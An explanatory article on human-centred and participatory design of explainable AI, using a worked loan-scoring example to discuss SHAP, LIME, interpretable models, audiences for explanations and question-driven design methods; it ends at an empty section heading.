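# Participatory and human-centred design of explainable AI

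## What explainable AI is and who needs explanations

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to methods and designs that explain why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. It is meant for doctors who read a computed diagnosis, judges who see a risk score before they set bail, and people whose loan application a bank has turned down. What an explanation should contain depends a good deal on who is asking, and designers have two broad ways of finding out. In human-centred design, they study people's needs and test whether their designs meet those needs. In participatory design, some of those people help make the design decisions.

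People need explanations of AI because of how most AI systems are now made. A programmer who writes a rule can point to it later, but in machine learning an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs fit a large set of past cases, and nobody writes down a reason for any of those numbers. A person can read a model that has only three of them. A neural network passes its inputs through many layers of calculation, and an engineer who reads every number in it will still learn little about why it produced a particular output. Such a model is usually called a black box. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for anyone to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret, which may be simple.

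### A lender's score

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in current job

Income and debt are in units of $10,000. The lender approves anyone who scores 6 or more. An applicant who earns $50,000, owes $20,000 and has been in the job for a year scores 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, so the lender refuses the loan.

Anyone who can multiply can check that refusal. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, call a model of this sort directly interpretable, meaning that most of the people who deal with it can understand it as it stands. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, uses a weaker standard, under which a model is interpretable if someone well versed in machine learning can in principle follow it. Whether a model is readable therefore depends on the reader. Logistic regression,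 a standard credit-scoring formula, meets Górski's standard, but most borrowers would not understand it.

Financial firms often use models that are harder to read. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting was the most common type of model, with 32% of all reported uses, not only those in lending. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. If the lender replaced its formula with several hundred such trees, the applicant might still score 5, but the lender could no longer show the score as a line of arithmetic. It would need a second method to produce an explanation afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation.

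### Feature attribution

Feature attributions, the most widely used explanations of this kind, give each input (or feature) a number for its contribution to the output, measured from a starting point. In the lending example, the natural starting point is the average applicant, who earns $60,000, owes $10,000, has three years in the job and scores 12. The refused applicant scores 7 points lower, and the attributions divide those 7 points among the three inputs.

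| Input | Weight | Refused applicant | Average applicant | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income ($10,000s) | 2 | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Debt ($10,000s) | −3 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Years in job | 1 | 1 | 3 | −2 |

For a linear model whose inputs are independent of one another, each input's attribution is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives this rule as a special case of its general method, SHAP.

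The general method matters when inputs interact. If the lender deducts a 4-point penalty from anyone who both owes more than $10,000 and has spent less than two years in the job, the refused applicant's score drops to 1, while the average applicant's stays at 12. To divide the penalty between the inputs, SHAP starts from the average applicant and switches the values to the refused applicant's one at a time. If debt changes first, the penalty appears only when job history changes, so all of it is attributed to job history. In the opposite order, it is attributed to debt. SHAP averages over every possible order, so debt and job history each receive half the penalty, and the attributions become −2, −5 and −4. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values and use them to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players.

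Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive method with three properties: the attributions and the starting value sum exactly to the model's output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's attribution never falls when a change to the model raises that input's contribution. But as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, this result holds only once someone has chosen what the model should output when some inputs are unknown, and that choice changes the attributions. The attributions also depend on the point of comparison, which *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes as typically an average output or the output for some baseline input. Suppose the refused applicant is compared with one who has the same income and debt but two years in the job, and who therefore scores 6 and gets the loan. The attributions are then 0, 0 and −1, and the same refusal seems to have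 nothing to do with debt.

LIME, an older method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), produces similar numbers by approximating any classifier near a single case. It makes many slightly altered copies of the case, runs the classifier on each, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum with few terms. The simple model's weights are the explanation. In the paper's experiments, people without expertise in machine learning could use LIME to pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Lundberg and Lee later showed that LIME's simple model has the same additive form as SHAP, but that its rules of thumb for weighting the copies can violate the first or third of their properties.

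Both ideas spread well beyond research. In the Bank of England survey, 81% of the firms using AI applied an explainability method; 72% used rankings of feature importance and 64% used Shapley values. Even so, 46% of firms using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood their systems, mostly because they had bought them from someone else.

### The case for readable models

Rudin thinks that most of this effort is misplaced for high-stakes decisions. A post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and the lender could use it instead. If the explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, then one explanation in ten is wrong and nobody knows which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but misstate how the model produced them. In American data on re-arrest, age and criminal history correlate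 with race, so a stand-in model could predict a risk score well by using race even if the original model never used it. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it concluded that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in American courts, depended on race. Such a stand-in lacks faithfulness, the accuracy with which an explanation reflects what the system did.

This objection applies only partly to SHAP, since exact SHAP values always add up to the score they explain. But they explain only one applicant's score, and don't show that the next applicant, with slightly more debt, will incur a penalty.

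People usually defend black-box models on the grounds that they are more accurate. Lundberg and Lee start from the premise that complex models often predict best on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful columns. A model with three rules about age and past offences predicted re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In Rudin's own work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. Lending data are similar, so Rudin's argument applies strongly to the lender. It applies less well to text and images. Rudin holds that image models can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, but nobody has a short formula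 that can replace a large language model, and models of that general class already made up 17% of the uses in the British survey.

### Who is asking

Even when a model is readable, someone has to decide what to tell people about it. Arya and colleagues observe that a refused applicant wants to know the main reasons for the refusal and what to do about it. The attributions −2, −3 and −2 help somewhat with the reasons but not much with the remedy. They point to debt, but the applicant is only one point short and could gain that point with another year in the job, $5,000 more income or about $3,300 less debt. A statement of what would have had to differ for the applicant to be approved is a counterfactual explanation, which answers a different question from attribution. Górski doubts that either is enough. EU consumer credit law entitles borrowers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of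 an automated credit assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision, and Górski reads this as a right to a legal justification of the refusal as well as a technical account of the score.

The loan officer instead worries about whether to follow the score for a particular applicant. Arya and colleagues suggest showing the officer similar past applicants and what the lender decided about them or, if earlier officers wrote down their reasons, an explanation in the same terms. The officer may also know something the formula leaves out, such as that the applicant changed jobs last year for better pay. An officer who can see the formula can tell that it includes the applicant's short time in the job but not the reason for it.

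A developer wants to know where the model is more and less reliable, to improve it. A regulator wants to know how the whole system behaves and whether that is lawful, and cares little about any one applicant. The weights 2, −3 and 1 are more useful to the regulator than any set of attributions. The weight on years in the job would probably draw the regulator's attention, because older people have had longer to build up tenure. Górski warns of inputs like this, which seem neutral but act as proxies for race or gender in credit scoring.

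Different groups can want conflicting things from an explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formal documentation regulators and auditors ask for may conflict with the simplicity end-users want. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) note a sharper conflict in lending, where applicants who understand their score may be able to game it, so the lender has a reason to keep explanations vague.

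The largest division among these people is between users, such as the loan officer, who work with a system's output, and affected people, such as the applicant, whom the system helps make decisions about. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) counts as "users" both hands-on operators and everyone involved in a process that the system influences. This broad definition obscures the difference between an officer, who sees hundreds of scores and can learn when to distrust them, and an applicant, who may see one letter. *Information That Matters* (2024) finds that explanations rarely address what affected people want to know. In its interviews about two systems, one predicting employment and one monitoring health, people new to AI asked about the data and the setting in which each system would operate.

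The line between users and affected people is sometimes blurred. Someone planning a route on a phone is both. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about medicine, where the doctor works with the system's advice but the patient has the final say on treatment. In the loan case, they also divided the users into counter staff, who run the system, and senior employees, who make the real decisions by setting the rule for acting on its output. A person's needs also change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool while learning to use it, and later wants the reasoning about a particular patient.

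### Designing for people and designing with them

ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), an international standard reviewed and confirmed in 2025, covers human-centred design throughout the life of a computer system. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Ergonomics of human-system interaction*, which has identical text, defines human-centred design as an approach that makes systems usable and useful by focusing on users, their needs and their requirements. The definition does not specify who makes the decisions, and in practice designers do. For example, a lender following it might interview refused applicants, draft three versions of the refusal letter and keep the one that applicants understood best.

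In a participatory project, the applicants or the loan officers would help decide what the letter is for. They might also ask why years in the job counts at all. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues contrast the question of how to design systems that fit people with the question of how to make it possible for people to design their own. Projects range between these two approaches, and *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that it is hard to tell how much real power any approach called participatory gives participants.

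The second question came out of the labour movement. *Participatory Design* (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996) traces the field to Norway in the early 1970s, when the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the Iron and Metalworkers Union on an agreement that gave unions a part in decisions about new workplace technology. *User Participation* (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994) dates that project to 1971–73 and lists textbooks and training programmes among its results. DEMOS in Sweden and DUE in Denmark followed later in the decade. The researchers on all three projects assumed that workers and employers have opposed interests, and that researchers ought to help the side with less power.

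Strong unions were not enough while vendors controlled what was on sale, so the next project set out to design an alternative. The Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated UTOPIA, which began in 1981 and dealt with page make-up and image processing for newspapers. The researchers first wrote formal descriptions of the planned system, but the printers found these too abstract to discuss. The researchers then switched to mock-ups, with a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer and screens drawn on paper, so that the printers could demonstrate their work by doing it. The vendor ran short of money and never released the commercial product, though the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* tried out a pilot of the image system. Bødker and colleagues, who took part in the project, regard the method as the more important result.

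Bjerknes and Bratteteig are less satisfied with UTOPIA. The typists who keyed in journalists' copy, most of them women, also stood to gain or lose from the new technology, but Bjerknes and Bratteteig found little sign of their interests in the work agreements UTOPIA approved, and participation had strengthened the group that took part. A lender could easily make the same mistake by designing explanations with its loan officers that serve the officers well but do not help applicants.

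The much younger name "human-centered explainable AI" was introduced by Ehsan and Riedl (2020) in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, along with the question "explainable to whom?", which Tomsett and colleagues had asked in nearly the same words two years before. The name is still in use. Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) wrote *Not All Explanations Are Sought* for a workshop of that name at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. In Ehsan and Riedl's case study, sixty people played the arcade game *Frogger* and gave a reason aloud for each move. A neural network trained on more than 2,000 of these remarks learned to produce similar ones for an AI agent that plays the game. One version of the network received only the small window of the screen that the agent used, while the other received the whole screen and so could mention things the agent had never taken into account. Viewers generally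 preferred the more detailed remarks, which the whole-screen version was built to produce. People's liking for an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is faithful, and Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that their technique sacrifices an accurate view of the agent's decision process for speed.

They recommend participatory design as one of several strategies because it challenges the balance of power between designer and user. In their *Frogger* work, however, the researchers alone decided what to build. The players supplied the words, and the viewers who watched the agent later judged the results.

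## The criticism that explanations are designed for technologists

Three years before the *Frogger* study, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most AI researchers who work on explanation build explanations for themselves. Their subtitle, which begins *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum*, alludes to a book in which the software designer Alan Cooper blamed bad software on companies that leave design decisions to programmers, who then design for people like themselves. In explainable AI, the people who decide what counts as a good explanation are often those who understand the models best. Miller and colleagues expected this approach to fail in many cases. They wanted researchers to start from what philosophers and psychologists know about explanation, and to test the resulting explanations on people.

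Miller and colleagues went through the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI to see whether researchers were already drawing on studies of how people explain things and testing their explanations with people. Other researchers in the field had suggested all of the papers. Of the 23 papers, 17 were about explainable AI. Five of those cited experimental research on how people explain things, and one of the five built on it. Eleven cited none, and one had a reference that Miller and colleagues could not find. Four of the 17 tested their explanations with people, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to test.

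The sample is tiny, and Miller and colleagues call it illustrative. It also shows that citing psychology is separate from testing on people. The paper that introduced LIME cited no research on human explanation, but its developers ran a series of experiments with people, and Miller and colleagues praise the work. They recommend the psychology mainly to researchers who can't run such a series.

### How people explain things to each other

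*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on more than 250 publications to describe what AI researchers could borrow from them. Miller separates finding the causes of an event from explaining it to someone, and thinks that much of explainable AI stops after finding the causes, which is often the easier part. By this standard, the attributions of −2, −3 and −2 in the lending example are material for an explanation that somebody still has to give.

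People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, which Miller calls the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "because she was hot" explains why she didn't leave it shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since the heat would be a reason to do that too. People often leave the foil unsaid. The refused applicant could have several in mind, and each one changes the attributions. Suppose the same lender approved this applicant two years ago, on an income of $40,000, a debt of $10,000 and four years in a previous job.

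| The applicant's question | Comparison | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why is my score lower than most people's? | Average applicant, score 12 | −2 | −3 | −2 |
| Why did you approve my colleague? | Same income and debt, two years in job, score 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Why did you approve me two years ago? | Earlier application, score 9 | +2 | −3 | −3 |

SHAP therefore already gives a contrastive explanation, but the lender picks the contrast. Miller suggests that when nobody states a foil, a system could assume the normal case. For instance, a system that assesses someone as having glaucoma could show them a comparison with typical people who do not have it. The average applicant works reasonably well as a default here, because a score of 12 gets the loan. At a lender that refuses most people, the average applicant might be refused too, and the comparison would do little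 to show how to get approved. Some philosophers also doubt that every question has a foil. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity and want a full causal explanation.

People usually explain an event by giving only one or two causes. A psychologist diagrammed a story of a few paragraphs about a fatal car crash and found more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people mention very few of them. They tend to pick the unusual ones. Faulty seals seem to explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, because oxygen is present at every launch. People also favour causes that someone could have controlled. In one experiment, participants read about a Mr Bianchi, who came home late after four delays and found his wife unconscious. Asked which delay they would undo, most chose his decision to stop at a bar,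 wherever it came in the sequence.

A tool that ranks inputs by the size of their attributions would put the loan applicant's debt first. The applicant might think first of changing jobs, which was deliberate and unusual. Choosing which causes to mention also gives the lender some freedom to avoid awkward subjects. If its letter mentions only the debt, the lender gives a real cause without having to defend its use of how long the applicant had been in the job.

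One experiment described in Miller's survey counts against keeping explanations short. Kulesza and colleagues gave participants explanations of song recommendations, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the causes they covered. Participants understood the recommender best when the explanations were both correct and complete. They liked correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when they got them. A careful designer who followed Miller's advice on selection would produce roughly this kind of explanation.

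Miller also finds that people want causes more than probabilities. A student who asks why they got only 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students scored about 50%. Explaining why most students got that score would help, and explaining why this student did would help more. Telling the applicant that people with scores below 6 often default has the same weakness. The attributions are better because they refer to the applicant's own debt, but they don't explain why each $10,000 of debt lowers the score by three points. The lender could add that past borrowers with larger debts defaulted more often, but that is another statistic. A model that has learned only correlations may not contain a deeper cause.

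Finally, Miller treats explanation as a social exchange, in which the explainer says what the other person needs and leaves out what they already know. Applicants know their own income but may not know that the lender counts years in the job, so that input may deserve more space in the letter than its −2 suggests. They may also want to ask a follow-up question, which they can do with a loan officer but not with a table.

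Most of the experiments behind these findings concern everyday events, often in short invented stories. Miller infers that people will want similar explanations from machines, partly because people tend to attribute human-like traits to artificial agents. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a particular letter explaining a loan decision works.

### Who reads the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from roughly thirty organisations to find out who was reading explanations in practice. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and most of these struggled to find out why their models performed badly. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations, and the paper tabulates eight cases. Machine learning engineers read the explanations in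 five cases, and loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three, but no case lists the people affected by the models as readers.

One organisation explained credit models for financial institutions. Before launch, risk analysts checked the Shapley values to see whether the model relied on the same features a person would. Customer support staff could also use the values to tell people what percentage of a decision each feature accounted for. The refused applicant would hear that debt accounted for about 43% of the decision, and income and time in the job for about 29% each, but not that the score was one point short. The organisation hoped eventually to show its explanations directly to borrowers.

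Indifference was only part of the problem. Many of the interviewees wanted to explain decisions to the public, but the explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, some took too long to compute, and some risked exposing private data. For example, an insurer tried to tell drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums. The calculation was slow, and when the insurer let it finish, it often picked out the same few outliers for every driver.

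The interviews are about seven years old, and most of the organisations that described their use of explanations belonged to one non-profit network, the Partnership on AI. Explanation methods have since become common in finance, according to the Bank of England's 2024 survey, but borrowers do not necessarily see the Shapley values that many firms use.

If engineers and data scientists are the main audience, the tools should at least suit them. *Interpreting Interpretability*, presented by Kaur, Nori and colleagues at the 2020 CHI conference, tested whether they do. The researchers trained models to predict whether people in American census data earned more than $50,000, and set up six common problems for participants to find. In one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so that the model's predictions jumped at that age. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company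 then examined a model. Five used SHAP. The other six had a generalised additive model, a readable model that adds up one curve for each input, much as the lender's formula adds up straight lines.

Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as caught if a participant showed any suspicion or confusion about it. Participants still caught an average of 2.5 of the six problems, and only four people noticed the one involving age. Participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

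A survey of 197 people with machine learning experience produced similar results. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant on a chart explaining a single prediction, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. About half of the participants saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs looked the most important. Compared with the other participants, they had less confidence in the model, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and thought the model was about as ready to deploy.

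These results suggest that Miller and colleagues' distinction between technologists and other users is slightly misplaced. The tools may suit the researchers who invent them, but data scientists, who are also technologists, often misread them. However, more experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

### In defence of explanations for developers

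Developers still have good reasons to want explanations. One company in Bhatt and colleagues' study had trained a system to detect raised cheeks in video of drivers, and found that it relied on the mouth, because people's cheeks rise when they smile. An engineer needs to know that, and the driver benefits from the fix without seeing the explanation. The refused applicant would also be better off if the lender's engineers caught a fault in the formula before anyone used it.

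Miller and colleagues accept much of this. They do not think every paper needs an experiment with people, and they consider indirect tests reasonable for early-stage methods. Explanations in science can also be an exception, because when a researcher uses one to discover how a natural system works, other experts can check the discovery itself. The criticism is strongest when researchers build a tool for loan officers or borrowers without testing it on either group. Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that tools for engineers also need testing on engineers.

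### Rudin's different criticism

Rudin also thinks the field has strayed from real problems, but wants to change the models. Miller's advice could help a lender explain a black box to its customers, but Rudin would have the lender replace it with an interpretable model when the stakes are high, because even a good explanation of the output leaves some faults in place.

The COMPAS risk score does not account for how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With a readable model, they could see what was missing. Typing errors are another problem. If people mistype 1% of the roughly 130 inputs to COMPAS, about 73% of forms will contain a mistake, assuming the mistakes are independent. The resulting score could be wrong even if its explanation were faithful and easy to follow.

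Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A lender would then have to give up its several hundred decision trees if the three-term formula predicted defaults equally well. A weaker rule would make organisations that introduce a black box report how accurate the readable alternatives are, so the lender could keep the trees but would have to publish the comparison. Rudin admits that good readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies find them harder to profit from, but still considers the extra work small compared with the harm a flawed model can do in a high-stakes decision.

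Kaur and colleagues' experiment offers some support. Their readable model was about as accurate as the boosted trees that SHAP explained (0.907 against 0.904), and survey participants read its charts more accurately and with less mental effort than SHAP's. But they misread those charts too. One data scientist using the readable model accepted the jump at age 38, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". A lender that switched to a readable formula would still have to find out how its officers and applicants interpreted it.

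### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Designing explanations around what people like is risky because people sometimes prefer a less likely explanation. Miller describes experiments in which the psychologist Tania Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms with either one disease or several separate ones. Many chose the single disease even when the combination was more likely, though fewer did so when they saw the combined probability. People also prefer explanations that fit what they already believe. Miller concludes that if a system's purpose is to win trust, simplicity and fit with prior beliefs may matter at least as much as likelihood, and that persuading someone could sometimes matter more than telling them the true cause.

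This advice could easily produce a false refusal letter. An applicant who once missed a credit card payment would probably believe a letter that gave this as the reason, although the lender's formula has no input for it. Such a letter would be plausible but not faithful to the formula. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines a plausible explanation as one that seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it reflects how the model reasoned.

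Researchers disagree about whether explanations should aim at all for plausibility, meaning agreement with human expectations. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, includes plausibility among the qualities an explanation should have, partly because it helps people accept the explanation. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the worry that treating plausibility as a mark of quality might encourage deception.

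The credit organisation in Bhatt and colleagues' study found that LIME gave explanations that did not match human intuition. It may have been right to distrust them, since LIME's results can vary with the random samples it draws. But a strange explanation may also accurately describe a model that has learned something strange. A lender that discards explanations because they look odd could lose its best evidence of a fault in the model.

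Most of Miller's advice doesn't require any of this. The explanation "You were one point short, and another year in your job would have made up the difference" is brief and contrastive, and it is true of the formula even though it leaves most of it out. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which draws on Miller, similarly recommends giving up completeness rather than fidelity. An AI expert quoted in the paper warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in critical areas of medicine.

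With the lender's formula, anyone can check whether the letter is true, but this is much harder with a black box. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot directly observe how a language model reaches its output, so they measure the faithfulness of explanations with indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. This difficulty strengthens Rudin's case in situations where a readable model would be adequate.

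### How much has changed since 2017

Researchers now know Miller's ideas much better. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation for large language models, treats contrast as a core dimension of explanation, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. It is no longer fair to say that the field as a whole ignores social science. But users still run into the original problem. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, users found technically correct explanations unintelligible, and asked for concrete examples and for explanations linked to the care setting they worked in.

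Testing seems to have changed less. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database for papers on explainable AI from the previous decade and found 18,254. Searching the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" left 253. After reading those, they concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested an explanation with people.

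That percentage is almost certainly too low. The list of phrases did not include "user study", so it would have missed any paper that described its experiment only in those words. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their figure were ten times too low, the share would be just 7%. They also cite Nauta and colleagues' review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. That share is probably closer to the truth for prominent work.

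Suh and colleagues also say, mistakenly, that none of the papers on the 2017 reading list included testing with people. Miller and colleagues' own table shows that four of the 14 relevant papers with something to test did. The samples are too different to show a trend, but one in five is no better than four in 14. Knowing about the criticism does not seem to help much either. Of the 253 papers, 11 cited Miller and colleagues, and five of those had no human evaluation.

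The tests that researchers did run were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many recruited students to test tools meant for specialists such as doctors or pilots, and some relied on two or three experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the system was explainable, yes or no, which is a test that a convincing but false explanation could pass.

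## Finding out what people need explained

Designers decide who an explanation is for and what it should cover before anyone tests it. Researchers have developed several ways to make those decisions earlier and on better evidence, usually by asking the intended readers what they want to know. This works less well when people don't know what to ask, or when they like explanations that don't help them much.

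### Describing the people

Designers often sort people by job ("engineer", "end user") or by expertise ("novice", "expert"). Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to both in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*. Some schemes group doctors and patients together as "consumers" of a computed diagnosis, although doctors know far more about medicine. Such labels also tie people's goals to their role or expertise. Most schemes treat debugging as a job for engineers, but doctors and patients may notice errors that an engineer would miss.

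Suresh and colleagues therefore describe people's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (learned from textbooks), instrumental (learned by using tools) or personal (learned from experience). Each kind can concern machine learning, the field the data come from, or the wider social setting. The loan officer has instrumental knowledge of lending but perhaps none of machine learning. The applicant may know from experience what it is like to live in a neighbourhood where banks used to refuse everyone. An applicant who works as a statistician could also follow the lender's formula and would learn little from a letter written for "lay users".

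Suresh and colleagues sort needs into three levels. At the top are two long-term goals, understanding the model and trusting it. Below these are seven objectives, including improving the model, justifying a decision to someone else and contesting a decision. At the bottom are specific tasks, each of which can serve several objectives. For example, if someone found that the formula put young people at a disadvantage, an applicant could use the finding to contest a refusal, and a regulator could use it to check whether the lender was obeying the law.

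When Suresh and colleagues applied these categories to 58 papers, they found 21 that discussed justifying decisions and 21 that discussed debugging or improving a model. Only seven discussed contesting a decision, and six discussed finding out how a system uses one's data. Those papers mostly made a legal case for meeting the need and did not develop methods to meet it. Applicants are more likely than engineers to have either need, so the imbalance fits the complaint that the field mostly serves its own members.

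The framework draws on published literature, including law and participatory research, rather than new interviews, so it could miss needs that nobody has written about. It is most useful for deciding whom to recruit. Medical students could stand in for doctors in some tests because they have similar formal knowledge, but people who have never worried about getting a loan would be poor substitutes for loan applicants.

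### The question bank

Once designers know whom to ask, they need a way to record the answers. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treat an explanation as the answer to a question and so describe people's needs as the questions they might ask. (This is Sarah Miller of IBM, not the Miller who surveyed research on human explanation.) Their XAI Question Bank has nine main types of question:

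- **Data:** what did the system learn from?
- **Output:** what does the result mean, and how should I use it?
- **Performance:** how often is the system wrong, and in which cases?
- **How:** how does the system work overall?
- **Why:** why did this case get this result?
- **Why not:** why did it not get a different one?
- **What if:** what would the result be if this input changed?
- **How to be that:** what would have to change to get a different result?
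- **How to still be this:** what could change without altering the result?

Liao and colleagues drew up their first list of questions without asking users. They started from the kinds of explanation that existing algorithms could produce and worked out which questions each could answer, with help from earlier research on questions about software. They then took the list to 20 design and user-experience practitioners at IBM, asked them what their products' users wanted to know, and went through the question types with them on cards.

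The interviews produced 170 user questions, of which 124 (73%) fitted the nine types. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and put the remaining 24 in an extra category, with questions about how the system changes over time, what its terms mean and what other people have experienced with it. The fit is good for a list that started from algorithms, though some of the questions came up after the practitioners had seen the cards, which probably improved the fit.

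"Why" questions came up for every product, usually after a surprising result. In such cases people often want to know why they did not get the result they expected. Miller's account of human explanation treats that expected result as the unstated contrast in the question. In one practitioner's tool for managing sales stock, LIME could attribute an item's poor prospects to its boot cut but could not show whether a skinny cut would sell better. The practitioners reported only three questions of the "what if" and "how to be" types. Liao and colleagues suggest that demand for such explanations might grow if people knew they were possible.

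The study's main weakness is that it relied on designers to describe users' needs. The designers all worked for one company, mostly on tools for analysis and decision support. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Sipos and colleagues that applied the bank to end users' needs and extended it.

Other researchers have used question types to choose and compare explanations. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) rates systems partly by which types of question they can answer. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require of explanations under EU data protection law, used a table based on Liao, Gruen and Miller's work to pick methods that covered as many questions as possible. Wide coverage makes sense when comparing methods, but a refusal letter that answered all nine types of question would probably make it hard for the applicant to find the answer they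 cared about.

### From questions to a design

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) describes four steps for choosing among the questions and turning them into a design.

1. Designers ask users what the AI would have to answer to be useful, effective and trustworthy. They also ask why each person wants to know and what a good answer would look like.
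2. They group similar questions and decide which groups matter most. They sort people's reasons separately, because two people can ask the same question for different reasons.
3. Designers and engineers match each group to a technique, using a guide that suggests SHAP or LIME for "why" questions, for instance, and counterfactual methods for "how to be that".
4. They build a prototype, check it against the reasons from step 2, and revise it.

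In 2020, a team at a technology company used the process on a system that predicted patients' risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, six asked how to reduce the risk, five asked about the training data and four about performance. On performance, they wanted to know where the system was weak, such as which patients it worked less well for, and nobody asked for a standard accuracy figure.

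For "how to be that" questions, the first prototype listed the features that would lower a patient's predicted risk the most if they changed. The list included a past emergency visit and a mood disorder, which were of little use to a doctor deciding the next step in a patient's care. One participant had already warned that suggestions must be practical: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody could change, and the team linked the others to actions, such as ordering a pneumonia vaccine or joining a programme to quit smoking. The list suited the type of question people were asking, and the team saw that it was inadequate only because they had also recorded why people were asking.

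Technical convenience still shaped the design. The company had already chosen a neural network for its performance, and to answer "why" questions, the team picked a method whose code it could reuse from an earlier project. Liao and colleagues note that on a newer project, people's questions could also influence the choice of model, even leading a team to choose a simpler one that performs less well. Rudin would question whether a simpler model has to perform less well.

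The team did not interview patients, and four of its nine participants came from the company itself. Liao and colleagues do not report the final system or the last round of user research, for commercial reasons. The case therefore shows that the process can identify a bad design, but not that the finished explanations helped doctors make better decisions.

If the lender followed the same steps, it might end up with questions like the following. These are invented, and a real lender would have to collect its own.

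| Who asks | Question and type | Need behind it | Suitable explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me? (why) | To check that the lender had the facts right | The three inputs and the sum: 10 − 6 + 1 = 5, when approval takes 6 |
| Applicant | What would get me approved? (how to be that) | To decide what to do next | $5,000 more income, about $3,300 less debt, or another year in the job |
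| Applicant | What if I paid off $10,000 first? (what if) | To test a plan before spending the money | A calculator showing that the score would rise to 8 |
| Officer | Does the score reflect why this person changed jobs? (data) | To avoid counting the same fact twice | A list of the inputs, with a note that reasons for changing jobs are not among them |
| Officer | How reliable is it for people who have just changed jobs? (performance) | To decide whether to override it | Repayment records of past borrowers who had recently changed jobs |
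| Officer | How close was this approved applicant to a refusal? (how to still be this) | To decide whether to look more closely | The margin: someone who scores 12 could owe $20,000 more and still get the loan |
| Officer | What may I do with a score of 5? (output) | To know whether an override is allowed | The lender's own rule for acting on scores |

The lender could answer most of these from its formula. The question about reliability is harder, because applicants it refused have no repayment record with it. The lender may know how often approved borrowers who had just changed jobs defaulted, but to answer honestly it would have to admit that it doesn't know how many of those it refused would have repaid.

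### What pathologists wanted to know first

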